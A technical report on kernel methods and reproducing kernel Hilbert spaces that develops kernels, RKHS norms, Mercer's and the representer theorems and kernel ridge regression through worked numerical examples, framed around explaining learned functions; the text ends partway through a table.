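# Kernel methods and reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces as a basis for explaining learned functions

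## What is a kernel, and what kind of similarity does it measure?

In machine learning, a kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number measuring how alike they are. Kernel methods are algorithms that learn from data through these numbers. James Mercer studied kernels in 1909 in his work on integral equations, and Nachman Aronszajn published a general theory in 1950. Kernels became widely used in machine learning in the 1990s with the support vector machine, a method for sorting inputs into classes. Neural networks have since displaced kernel methods in most large applications. However, many kernel methods, unlike ordinary neural networks, learn a function that is exactly a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. This makes them useful for studying what it takes to explain a learned function, and how much of the answer applies to neural networks.

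### The learning problem

A supervised learning algorithm starts with training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each pairing an input with its correct output, such as a photograph with its label or the details of a house with its price. The algorithm uses them to choose a function f that should also give good outputs for new inputs. Infinitely many functions pass through the same n points, and most of them are useless in between, so a close fit to the examples is not enough. Regularisation narrows the choice by adding a penalty for complicated functions to the training error, so that the algorithm chooses a much simpler function even if it fits the examples slightly worse. In a kernel method, the kernel determines which functions count as complicated.

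A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. Gradient descent sets the parameters by repeatedly calculating how the training error would change if each parameter moved slightly, then shifting them all a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The trained parameters do not show which training examples influenced a given output.

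In this report, explaining a prediction means accounting for it in terms of things a person can check, such as particular training examples or parts of the input. The account must match the model's actual computation, not just sound plausible. Auditing a model means using the model and its training data to check what it will do and why, including on inputs nobody has tried yet, with a stated guarantee where one exists.

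### Similarity as an inner product

Learning requires some link between new inputs and old ones. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, start from the loose idea that a new input should receive the output of the training examples it resembles. Comparing class labels is easy, since two labels are either the same or different. Comparing inputs requires a choice, and a kernel is a choice of the form

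k(x, z) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(z)⟩

Here Φ is the feature map, which sends an input to a vector of features, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The inner product is large when two vectors are long and point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they are more than 90 degrees apart. This measure of similarity depends on both direction and length. If the inputs are single numbers and the kernel is plain multiplication, then k(1, 1) = 1 but k(1, 10) = 10, so 1 counts as more similar to 10 than to itself. Dividing k(x, z) by the square root of k(x, x)·k(z, z) removes the effect of length and leaves the cosine of the angle between the feature vectors. For n training inputs, the kernel values of all pairs form an n by n table called the Gram matrix K.

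A small case shows where the features come from. Take inputs with two coordinates and the kernel k(x, z) = (x·z)², where x·z = x₁z₁ + x₂z₂. Expanding the square gives

(x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)² = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂²

and the right-hand side is the inner product of (x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²) with (z₁², √2 z₁z₂, z₂²). For x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), the short route gives 5² = 25. The long route through the feature vectors (1, 2√2, 4) and (9, 3√2, 1) gives 9 + 12 + 4 = 25.

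The extra feature x₁x₂ can make a hard problem easy. The lecture notes *Methodological approaches in Machine Learning* (Yannacopoulos, 2025) use four points that no straight line can separate by colour: (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are red, while (−1, 1) and (1, −1) are blue. Under the squared kernel, every pair of the same colour scores 4 and every pair of different colours scores 0. The simplest classifier that Hofmann and colleagues describe assigns a new input to the class with which it has the higher average kernel value, up to a constant that is zero for these points. The input (2, 1) averages 9 with the red points and 1 with the blue ones, so the classifier returns red. For any input, the red average minus the blue average is (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂, so the classifier correctly returns red if the coordinates have the same sign.

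That calculation never used a feature vector. In the same way, an algorithm that needs its inputs only through inner products can replace each inner product with k(x, z) and work in the feature space without computing any features. This is called the kernel trick. If the inputs have 100 coordinates and the kernel cubes the inner product instead of squaring it, the feature vector in the form given by Hofmann and colleagues has 100³, or one million, entries, while computing the kernel takes 100 multiplications, a sum and a cube.

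The number of features can even be infinite. For single numbers x and z, the Gaussian kernel is exp(−(x − z)²/2ℓ²), with ℓ a positive constant. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, write out its features as

x^p · exp(−x²/2ℓ²) / (ℓ^p √(p!)), for p = 0, 1, 2, …

At x = z = 1 and ℓ = 1, the first four features contribute 0.98 of the kernel value of 1, but no finite number of them reproduces the kernel for all x and z.

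A kernel can have more than one feature map. For example, the four-entry vector (x₁², x₁x₂, x₂x₁, x₂²) gives the same squared kernel as the three-entry vector above. *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning* (2009) points out that some useful kernels have no feature map that is easy to describe. One example is the diffusion kernel, which compares the nodes of a graph. Explanations of a prediction in terms of individual features depend on which equivalent feature map one picks, unlike explanations in terms of kernel values.

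### Why some similarity scores are not kernels

Suppose someone rates the similarity of three films, A, B and C. A and B score 0.9, B and C score 0.9, A and C score 0, and each film scores 1 with itself. These ratings may be sensible if A shares its cast with B and B shares its plot with C, but no three vectors have these inner products. Vectors of length 1 with an inner product of 0.9 are about 26 degrees apart, so the vectors for A and C can be at most 52 degrees apart, and their inner product must be at least 0.62.

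The general requirement is positive semidefiniteness. A symmetric function k satisfies it if, for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₙ,

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0

Every kernel satisfies it, because the double sum equals the squared length of the vector c₁Φ(x₁) + … + cₙΦ(xₙ), and a squared length cannot be negative. The film ratings do not: with c = (2, −3, 2), the sum is 17 − 21.6 = −4.6. An equivalent test uses the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, the factors by which the matrix scales those vectors that it keeps on the same line. None of them may be negative. For the matrix

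| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

the eigenvalues are 1 + 0.9√2, 1 and 1 − 0.9√2, or about 2.27, 1 and −0.27. Checking pairs one at a time would miss the problem. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, k(x, z)² ≤ k(x, x)·k(z, z), holds for each pair of films, and the conflict appears only when all three enter together.

Kernel methods commonly penalize complicated functions by their squared length. If that "squared length" can be negative, the penalty can turn into a reward, and the fitting problem may have no best solution.

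The requirement is also sufficient. Hofmann and colleagues explain that every symmetric function that meets it is an inner product under some feature map. (They and many others call the same condition "positive definite".) Some functions commonly called kernels do not always meet it. Yannacopoulos lists the sigmoid function tanh(c₁ x·z + c₂) among typical kernels, but with c₂ = −1 the zero vector's score with itself is tanh(−1) ≈ −0.76, and a vector's inner product with itself cannot be negative. Setting c₂ to zero does not make the function a kernel in general. Hofmann and colleagues cite a theorem that a function of x·z is a kernel in every inner-product space exactly when it has an everywhere convergent power series without negative coefficients, and the series of tanh begins t − t³/3.

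### Common kernels and the length scale

The linear kernel is x·z, with the coordinates as features. The polynomial kernel (x·z + c)^p, with c positive, also includes products of up to p coordinates as features. If c is zero, the features are only the products of exactly p coordinates. Both kernels depend on where the inputs lie relative to the origin. Another large group of kernels depends only on the distance r between the two inputs, relative to a length scale ℓ. The table gives their formulas and their values at three distances.

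| Kernel | k(x, z) | r = ℓ/2 | r = ℓ | r = 3ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | exp(−r²/2ℓ²) | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Matérn-5/2 | (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 r/ℓ) | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Matérn-3/2 | (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ) | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Laplacian | exp(−r/ℓ) | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The length scale determines how close two inputs must be to count as similar. Two inputs at distance 1 have a Gaussian kernel value of practically zero if ℓ = 0.1, 0.61 if ℓ = 1 and 0.995 if ℓ = 10. With a very short length scale, the Gram matrix approaches the identity matrix, and each training example is similar to almost nothing but itself. With a very long one, all entries approach 1 and the inputs become nearly indistinguishable. Between these extremes, a longer length scale gives functions that change less rapidly, as *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) notes for the Gaussian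 kernel. Conventions differ, so the length scales of two models may not be directly comparable. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, write the Gaussian kernel as exp(−r²/γ²), so their γ is √2 times the ℓ in the table.

The kernel's shape near r = 0 also matters. The Laplacian kernel has a sharp peak there, while the Gaussian is flat at the top and infinitely differentiable. The Matérn family connects the two through a smoothness parameter. It gives the Laplacian when the parameter is 1/2 and approaches the Gaussian as the parameter goes to infinity. Kanagawa and colleagues conclude that choosing a kernel means choosing how smooth the learned function will be.

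Karvonen and Oates argue that the Gaussian kernel is much too smooth for Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that treats the unknown function as random and uses the kernel as its covariance. Using this kernel means assuming that the function is analytic, so that its values in a small neighbourhood of any one point determine it everywhere else. They consider this assumption "rarely, if ever, true". Yet the Gaussian kernel is the default in widely used software such as scikit-learn, so a user who accepts the default makes a strong assumption, possibly without noticing. Karvonen and Oates recommend Matérn-3/2 or Matérn-5/2 when the user has no real prior knowledge. They concede that the Gaussian kernel is far less dangerous with noisy data than when the model must pass exactly through every point, and that it performs well in support vector machines.

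Kernels can also compare inputs that are not vectors of numbers, such as text or DNA. One string kernel that Hofmann and colleagues describe has a feature for every possible sequence of n characters. The feature's value is the sum of λ^l over all places where those characters occur in that order, with gaps allowed. Here l is the length of the stretch they span, and λ is a number between 0 and 1, so longer stretches count less. With n = 2, "cat" has the features ca = λ², at = λ² and ct = λ³, and "car" has ca = λ², ar = λ² and cr = λ³. They share only ca, so their kernel value is λ⁴. Dividing by the lengths of the two feature vectors gives 1/(2 + λ²), or 0.44 for λ = 0.5. "Cart" contains all three pairs found in "cat", and the two words have a normalized value of 0.57 for the same λ. Researchers have also built kernels for graphs, molecules and probability distributions.

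### Building kernels from other kernels

Few people check positive semidefiniteness from scratch. They combine known kernels by rules that preserve it:

- A sum of kernels with non-negative weights is a kernel. Its feature vector strings the separate feature vectors together.
- A product of two kernels is a kernel. Its features are all products of a feature from one and a feature from the other.
- A limit of kernels is a kernel, provided that the limit exists for every pair of inputs.
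- If k is a kernel and g any real-valued function of one input, then g(x) g(z) k(x, z) is a kernel.

The difference of two kernels may not be a kernel, because it can have negative eigenvalues. The Gaussian kernel can be built using the rules. Powers of x·z are kernels by the product rule, and exp(x·z/ℓ²) is a limit of weighted sums of these powers, so it is a kernel too. Multiplying it by g(x) g(z), where g(x) = exp(−‖x‖²/2ℓ²) and ‖x‖ is the length of x, gives the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖²/2ℓ²).

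Sums and products of kernels also measure similarity differently. Suppose two houses score 0.9 on a kernel for size and 0.1 on a kernel for location. The average is 0.5, so strong similarity in one respect is enough for a moderate score. The product is only 0.09, because a high product requires similarity in both respects. ANOVA kernels fall between the two. They multiply the one-coordinate kernels within each group of P coordinates and add up the results over all such groups, so P sets how many coordinates can interact at once.

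The Gaussian kernel on several coordinates is a product of Gaussian kernels on single coordinates. Karvonen and Oates note that this makes it easy to give each coordinate its own length scale. A coordinate whose length scale is much larger than the spread of its values hardly affects the kernel, and anyone can see this from the chosen length scales.

### The kernel as an assumption

A kernel specifies which inputs are alike, and we can inspect it before training. Inspection sometimes reveals a property that every model using the kernel must have. For example, the kernel (x·z)² gives x and −x identical feature vectors, and the learned function depends on its input only through that vector. Every model built on this kernel alone therefore gives the same output at x and −x, whatever the training data. This is enough reason to reject the kernel if the inputs are gains and losses, because the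 model could not distinguish a gain from a loss of the same size.

Hofmann and colleagues observe that Gaussian and polynomial kernels do not depend on how an image's pixels are arranged. If the pixels of all images are scrambled in the same way, every distance and inner product stays the same, and so does the Gram matrix. A face-recognition model using such a kernel would therefore do exactly as well on the scrambled images. These kernels also handle small shifts poorly. If a single white pixel on a black background moves by one place, the new image is as far from the old one as if the pixel had moved to the far corner. Text kernels can miss word order in the same way. A kernel that only compares which words two documents contain gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the highest possible similarity.

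Inspecting a kernel in this way has limits. The learned function also depends on the training outputs and the strength of the regularisation, so two models with the same kernel can make opposite predictions. Even when the kernel gives an exact similarity, it can be hard to judge whether that value is right, for example 0.4 for two photographs with a million pixels each. Practitioners also often tune the length scale on the training data, in which case an auditor has to examine the tuned kernel. Deep kernel learning, which Karvonen and Oates discuss briefly, passes both inputs through a neural network before comparing them and learns the network's parameters from the data, so the initial formula does not determine which inputs will end up alike.

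## What is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space?

To penalise complicated functions, a kernel method requires a number that measures how complicated a function is. Every kernel determines a set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and gives each function in that set a length, the RKHS norm, which serves as this measure.

### Functions as points in a space

Functions behave like vectors in that we can add two of them, or multiply one by a number, by doing the same to their values at each input. An inner product ⟨f, g⟩ on a set of functions gives each function a norm ‖f‖ = √⟨f, f⟩ and each pair of functions a distance ‖f − g‖. The set is a Hilbert space if it is also complete, which means that any sequence of functions whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the set. Without completeness, a sequence of ever better fits could approach a limit outside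 the set.

A standard example is L²(0, 1), the space of square-integrable functions on the interval from 0 to 1, where ⟨f, g⟩ is the integral of f(x)g(x). In this space, a small norm doesn't guarantee a small output at any particular input. For example, a triangular spike of height 1, centred on x = 0.5 and falling to zero at a distance δ on either side, has squared norm 2δ/3. This is 0.067 for δ = 0.1 and 0.00067 for δ = 0.001. As the spike narrows, its norm goes to zero, but its value at 0.5 remains 1. If the height is δ^(−1/4) instead, the value at 0.5 goes to infinity while the norm still goes to zero.

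USC's *Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space (RKHS)* (2023) adds the technical objection that the elements of L²(0, 1) are equivalence classes of functions. Two functions in the same class can differ at any single point, so an element of L²(0, 1) has no definite value at 0.5.

An RKHS is a Hilbert space of functions in which evaluation at every input is continuous. Evaluation at x takes a function f to the number f(x). Continuity means that if a sequence of functions converges to f in norm, their values at x converge to f(x). Because evaluation is linear, this is equivalent to a bound: for each x there is a number C such that |f(x)| ≤ C‖f‖ for every f in the space. The narrowing spikes show that no such C exists in L²(0, 1).

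A different norm solves the problem. Consider the functions on the same interval that start at f(0) = 0 and have a square-integrable derivative f′, and let ⟨f, g⟩ be the integral of f′(x)g′(x). Since f(t) is the integral of f′ from 0 to t, |f(t)| cannot exceed ‖f‖, so evaluation is continuous. The spike now has slopes of 1/δ and −1/δ, so its squared norm is 2/δ, which grows as the spike narrows, from 20 at δ = 0.1 to 2,000 at δ = 0.001.

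### The reproducing property

The Riesz representation theorem says that in a Hilbert space, every continuous linear operation that returns a number is an inner product with one fixed element of the space. In an RKHS, evaluation at x is such an operation, so the space contains a function rₓ with

f(x) = ⟨f, rₓ⟩ for every f in the space.

Gheondea (2025), in *An Operator Theoretical Approach to Mercer's Theorem*, derives the kernel from here in two steps. First, define k(x, z) = ⟨rₓ, r_z⟩. This is an inner product of one vector for x and one for z, so it is a kernel. Second, rₓ is itself a function in the space, so the formula above applies to it and gives rₓ(z) = ⟨rₓ, r_z⟩ = k(x, z). In other words, rₓ is the kernel with one input held at x. The usual notation for this function is k(·, x), where the dot stands for the free input, and the formula becomes the reproducing property:

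f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩

For the space of functions with f(0) = 0, the kernel is k(s, t) = min(s, t), the smaller of the two inputs. As a function of s, min(s, t) has slope 1 up to t and slope 0 afterwards. Its inner product with f is therefore the integral of f′ from 0 to t, which is f(t).

The reproducing property also shows what the norm measures. Applied to k(·, x) itself, it gives ‖k(·, x)‖² = k(x, x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then yields two bounds:

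|f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √k(x, x)

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(k(x, x) − 2k(x, z) + k(z, z))

The square root in the bound on f(x) − f(z) is the distance between the feature vectors of x and z. This distance is small when the inputs are similar under the kernel, so f can then give them very different outputs only if its norm is large. The bound on f(x) also applies to the difference between two functions. For a Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) = 1, so two functions at distance 0.01 in the RKHS differ by at most 0.01 at every input.

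### Building the space from a kernel

So far we have started with the space and derived the kernel from it. The Moore–Aronszajn theorem lets us start with the kernel instead, because it states that every kernel is the reproducing kernel of exactly one RKHS. Aronszajn credited the result to the American mathematician E. H. Moore in *Theory of reproducing kernels* (1950). The classical proof builds the space in three steps.

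1. Take the functions k(·, x) for all possible inputs x, along with all their finite weighted sums f = Σᵢ aᵢ k(·, xᵢ). The xᵢ can be any inputs and need not be training examples.
2. Define the inner product of f with another such sum g = Σⱼ bⱼ k(·, zⱼ) as ⟨f, g⟩ = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ). A function can sometimes be written as a weighted sum in more than one way, but the choice does not affect the result. The double sum equals Σᵢ aᵢ g(xᵢ) and also Σⱼ bⱼ f(zⱼ), so it depends only on the values of the two functions. Positive semidefiniteness ensures that ⟨f, f⟩ is never negative. Choosing g = k(·, x) gives ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩ = f(x), so the reproducing property already holds, and with it the bound on |f(x)|. That bound shows that only the zero function has norm zero.
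3. Add the limits. If the functions f₁, f₂, … get arbitrarily close to one another in norm, the same bound forces their values at each x to converge. The limiting values define a function f, which joins the space with the limit of the norms ‖fₙ‖ as its norm.

No other RKHS has the same kernel. Any RKHS with this kernel must contain every k(·, x) and therefore every finite linear combination of them, and the reproducing property fixes the norms of these combinations. It can contain nothing else except their limits, because a function f orthogonal to every k(·, x) has f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩ = 0 at every input. Choosing a kernel therefore also means choosing a set of functions and a penalty on them. Conversely, the space and its norm determine the kernel, because the Riesz theorem gives only one function rₓ for each x.

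Gheondea gives a shorter proof that starts from any feature map Φ and takes all functions f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩, where w is a vector of weights. Several weight vectors can produce the same function, and the RKHS norm is the length of the shortest one. This norm is the same for every feature map of the kernel. For example, the kernel (x·z)² on inputs with two coordinates has an RKHS of functions ax₁² + bx₁x₂ + cx₂², with squared norm a² + b²/2 + c². The function x₁x₂ therefore has a squared norm of 1/2. With the four features (x₁², x₁x₂, x₂x₁, x₂²), the weights (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, ½, ½, 0) both produce this function, and their squared lengths are 1 and 1/2. The classifier 4x₁x₂, which separates the red points from the blue ones, has a squared norm of 16/2 = 8.

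### Mercer's theorem and the cost of each component

The double sum in step 2 gives the norm of a function that is already a finite sum of kernel functions. Mercer's theorem leads to a formula for every function in the space, but it requires more of the kernel and the inputs. Mercer's original version covered inputs in a closed interval. In the general form that Gheondea proves, the conditions are:

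- The inputs form a compact metric space. For vectors of numbers, this means a closed and bounded set.
- The kernel is continuous.
- A measure ν assigns weight to regions of the input space. The total weight is finite, and every neighbourhood of an input x with k(x, x) ≠ 0 has some weight.

Under these conditions, consider the operation that turns a function f into a new function whose value at x is the integral of k(x, t)f(t) over all inputs t, weighted by ν. An eigenfunction is a function that this operation only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue. The theorem says that there are eigenfunctions φ₁, φ₂, … with positive eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … such that

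k(x, z) = Σₙ μₙ φₙ(x) φₙ(z)

The eigenfunctions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another in the space of functions that are square-integrable under ν. If the sum is infinite, it converges absolutely and uniformly, so a finite number of terms approximates the kernel equally well for all pairs of inputs. A function f = Σₙ cₙφₙ belongs to the RKHS exactly when the following sum is finite, and the sum is then its squared norm:

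‖f‖² = Σₙ cₙ²/μₙ

Because of the division by the eigenvalue, a component of a given size adds more to the squared norm when its eigenvalue is small. The eigenvalues add up to the integral of k(x, x), which is finite, so if there are infinitely many of them, they must shrink towards zero. The contribution of a component of fixed size then grows without limit.

The kernel min(s, t) on the interval from 0 to 1, with uniform weight, has eigenfunctions √2 sin((n − ½)πt) with eigenvalues 1/((n − ½)²π²). The first three eigenvalues are 0.405, 0.045 and 0.016, so one unit of the first, second or third component adds 2.5, 22 or 62 to the squared norm, respectively. These increases agree with the original definition of the squared norm as the integral of the squared slope, because each sine wave oscillates faster than the one before.

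The eigenfunctions depend on the measure ν, but the RKHS and its norm do not. If we give some inputs more weight, the same function generally splits into different components that contribute different amounts to its squared norm, although the total stays the same. A description of a learned function by its largest components therefore depends on the chosen distribution of inputs.

### A worked example with two inputs

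Take the Gaussian kernel with length scale 1 and the inputs 0 and 1, so that k(0, 0) = k(1, 1) = 1 and k(0, 1) = 0.607. How large a norm does a function need to have the value 1 at both inputs? By the representer theorem, the function with the smallest norm is a weighted sum of k(·, 0) and k(·, 1). The weights a₀ and a₁ must satisfy

a₀ + 0.607a₁ = 1

0.607a₀ + a₁ = 1

so both are 0.622. By step 2 of the construction, the squared norm is the sum of each weight times the value at its input, or 0.622 + 0.622 = 1.24.

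For the values 1 and −1, the weights are 2.54 and −2.54, and the squared norm is 2.54 + 2.54 = 5.08. The bound on |f(x) − f(z)| shows that no function taking these values has a smaller squared norm. The outputs differ by 2, and the squared distance between the feature vectors is 2 − 2k(0, 1) = 0.787, so the squared norm must be at least 2²/0.787 = 5.08.

The formula from Mercer's theorem gives the same squared norms if 0 and 1 are the only possible inputs and each has weight 1. The operation on functions is then multiplication by the Gram matrix, whose eigenvalues are 1.607 and 0.393. The vector of values (1, 1) is a multiple of the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue, so the function with those values has squared norm 2/1.607 = 1.24. The vector (1, −1) is a multiple of the other eigenvector, so its function has squared norm 2/0.393 = 5.08.

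The difference between the two costs depends strongly on the length scale:

| Length scale | k(0, 1) | Least squared norm for (1, 1) | Least squared norm for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 1.24 | 5.08 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 1.00 | 401 |

At length scale 0.1, whether the two outputs agree makes almost no difference to the norm. At length scale 10, giving the inputs opposite outputs requires a very large norm. A norm of 5 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the kernel. Even multiplying the kernel by 4 halves every norm, although the set of functions stays the same.

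### Universality and its limit

Some kernels severely restrict the available functions. Every function in the RKHS of (x·z)² takes the same value at x and −x, so none comes close to f(x) = x₁ on inputs of both signs. The Gaussian kernel's RKHS, by contrast, is dense in the continuous functions on any compact set, as *A Kernelization-Based Approach to Nonparametric Binary Choice Models* (2024) states. So for any continuous function g on the set and any tolerance ε > 0, the RKHS contains a function that stays within ε of g at every input in the set. Kernels with this property are called universal.

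Universality does not limit the norm that the approximation requires, and the RKHS need not contain g itself. The function of least norm through (0, 1) and (1, 1) rises to 1.10 at x = 0.5 and falls to 0.09 at x = 3. The only function in the Gaussian RKHS that is constant on an interval is the zero function. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problem* (Dette and Zhigljavsky, 2021) attributes this result to a 2008 textbook by Steinwart and Christmann, and its extension to all non-zero polynomials to Minh in 2010.

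Gheondea's description of the Gaussian RKHS leads to a short proof. For length scale 1 and single-number inputs, the functions in the space have the form

f(x) = exp(−x²/2) · (w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …)

with squared norm Σₚ p! wₚ². To get f(x) = 1, the series in brackets must equal exp(x²/2), which is 1 + x²/2 + x⁴/8 + x⁶/48 + …. The squared norm would then be

1 + 1/2 + 3/8 + 5/16 + …

These terms shrink only about as fast as 1/√m, where m is the position in the sum, and the total is infinite.

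The same calculation shows how the norm grows as bell curves in the space approach the constant function 1. Minh (2012), in *Further properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, showed that when the kernel's length scale is 1, the space contains exp(−sx²/2) if and only if 0 < s < 2. The constant function is the excluded case s = 0. For the curves in the space, the series gives a squared norm of 1/√(s(2 − s)). With s = 0.01, the curve stays within 0.005 of 1 for all x between −1 and 1, and its squared norm is 7.1. With s = 0.0001, it stays within 0.00005, and the squared norm is 71. Minh's condition also excludes narrow bell curves, those with a length scale of 1/√2 or less.

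The Gaussian kernel's RKHS contains no nonzero constant functions because the kernel is extremely smooth. Dette and Zhigljavsky prove the same for a larger class of infinitely differentiable kernels, including the Cauchy kernel 1/(1 + r²/ℓ²). They also describe how to tell from a function's values whether it belongs to the RKHS. If it does, the least norm needed to match its values at any set of points never exceeds its own norm; otherwise, the least norm grows without limit as the points fill the input set. Constant functions pass this test for the Laplacian kernel, which is less smooth. With length scale 1, matching the value 1 at evenly spaced points from 0 to 1 requires a squared norm of at least 1.46 for two points, and this minimum never exceeds 1.5 however many points are used.

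A function outside the space can still be learned approximately. Kanagawa and colleagues note that random functions drawn from a Gaussian process lie outside the RKHS of its covariance kernel with probability one whenever that space is infinite-dimensional, but that RKHS functions can approximate them well under suitable conditions. Being outside the space matters more for guarantees that assume the true function has a finite RKHS norm. For example, with a Gaussian kernel on an interval, such guarantees do not cover the constant function 1.

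*Returning The Favour* (2023) adds 1 to a kernel whose RKHS lacks constants, so that the RKHS of the new kernel contains them. If the original kernel is Gaussian, adding a constant c to a function from the original space then adds c² to its squared norm. Many kernel methods instead fit a separate constant and don't penalize it.

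## Why is the learned function a weighted sum over training examples?

The RKHS of a Gaussian kernel has infinitely many dimensions. Yet when a kernel method searches this whole space for the best compromise between training error and RKHS norm, the result always has the form

f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + a₂k(x, x₂) + … + aₙk(x, xₙ)

with one term for each training example. A model of this form, with or without an added constant, is a kernel machine. The number aᵢ is the coefficient of example i, and it is the same for every input x. The product aᵢk(x, xᵢ) is the example's contribution to the prediction at x.

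### The representer theorem

George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba proved the first version of the theorem behind this result, for squared errors, in a 1971 paper on spline functions. Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, extended it to almost any measure of training error. Suppose a method chooses f from an RKHS to minimise

c(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) + g(‖f‖)

where c measures how badly the outputs fit the training data and g is a strictly increasing function. The representer theorem states that every minimiser is a weighted sum of the functions k(·, x₁), …, k(·, xₙ). The proof has three steps.

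1. Split f into two parts, f = s + v. The part s is a weighted sum of the functions k(·, xᵢ), and v is orthogonal to all of them. Every function in the RKHS splits in this way.
2. Compare the training outputs. By the reproducing property, v(xᵢ) = ⟨v, k(·, xᵢ)⟩ = 0 at every training input. Therefore f and s have the same training outputs, and c is the same for both.
3. Compare the norms. Since s and v are orthogonal, ‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖v‖². If v is not zero, s has a smaller norm than f and a smaller penalty, so f is not a minimiser.

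The part v can change the prediction at a new input, but it cannot reduce the training error, and it always increases the penalty. The theorem therefore turns a search through an infinite-dimensional space into a search for n numbers. If a is the list of coefficients, the training outputs are the entries of Ka, and the squared norm is aᵀKa, the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j.

The proof requires only that c depend on f solely through f's values at the listed inputs. If the training error also involves outputs at unlabelled inputs, the sum needs terms for those inputs too. c can be infinite for some outputs, which imposes hard constraints such as an exact fit. It can also combine the outputs of several examples, and it need not involve labels. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of kernel principal component analysis, where c requires only that the training outputs have variance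 1.

The penalty has to depend on the RKHS norm. If g is flat in places, some minimisers may contain a part v, but there is always an equally good one without it. *The representer theorem for Hilbert spaces* (2012) proves the converse that, under mild conditions, only penalties that never decrease as the norm grows guarantee a minimiser without v in general. An earlier proof required the penalty to be differentiable.

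The theorem gives the form of minimisers but does not guarantee that one exists or is unique. If c is not convex, an algorithm may stop at a local minimum. The sum form still holds there, because shrinking a nonzero v slightly would lower the penalty.

### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression chooses the function that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖²

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. With the linear kernel, as the lecture notes *Modern Statistical Methods* explain, this is ordinary ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of a weight vector.

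By the representer theorem, it is enough to minimise ‖y − Ka‖² + λaᵀKa over the coefficients. Setting the derivative to zero gives

K(K + λI)a = Ky

where I is the identity matrix. One solution is

a = (K + λI)⁻¹y

K has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of K + λI is at least λ > 0 and the matrix is invertible. Finding the coefficients requires solving n linear equations, which takes a lot of computation when n is large.

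Kanagawa and colleagues note that the fitted function is unique even when K has no inverse. In that case, different sets of coefficients can give the same function. With the kernel (x·z)², for example, the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same kernel function, so only the sum of their coefficients affects the model. The Gaussian kernel always gives an invertible K for distinct inputs, so the coefficients are unique. Kanagawa and colleagues also average the squared errors instead of adding them, which changes the formula to (K + nλI)⁻¹y. Their λ is the λ used here divided by n.

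Multiplying the solution by K + λI gives Ka + λa = y. Since Ka contains the training outputs,

aᵢ = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/λ

Each training example's coefficient is the learned function's remaining error at that example, divided by λ. The coefficient is large when the error is large relative to λ, and zero when the function fits the label exactly.

### An example with three training inputs

Take the inputs 0, 1 and 3 with labels 1, 2 and −1, a Gaussian kernel with length scale 1, and λ = 0.1. The kernel values are k(0, 1) = 0.607, k(1, 3) = 0.135 and k(0, 3) = 0.011, and each input has similarity 1 to itself. The equations for the coefficients are

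1.1a₁ + 0.607a₂ + 0.011a₃ = 1

0.607a₁ + 1.1a₂ + 0.135a₃ = 2

0.011a₁ + 0.135a₂ + 1.1a₃ = −1

Using the first equation to eliminate a₁ from the other two leaves

0.766a₂ + 0.129a₃ = 1.449

0.129a₂ + 1.100a₃ = −1.010

Eliminating a₂ then gives 1.078a₃ = −1.255, so a₃ = −1.164. Working backwards, a₂ = 2.089 and a₁ = −0.231. The prediction at x = 2 is the sum of three contributions:

| Training input | Label | Coefficient | Similarity to 2 | Contribution |
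|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.231 | 0.135 | −0.031 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.089 | 0.607 | 1.267 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.164 | 0.607 | −0.706 |
| Total | | | | 0.530 |

The first example, at x = 0, has a label of 1 but a negative coefficient. The example at 1 alone contributes 1.267 at x = 0, which is more than the label. The example at 3 contributes −0.013 and the example at 0 contributes −0.231, which brings the output down to 1.023. The label minus the output is −0.023, which equals λ times the first example's coefficient.

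The sign of this coefficient also depends on λ:

| λ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Prediction at 2 | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | −0.486 | 2.475 | −1.330 | 0.629 | 5.79 |
| 0.1 | −0.231 | 2.089 | −1.164 | 0.530 | 4.53 |
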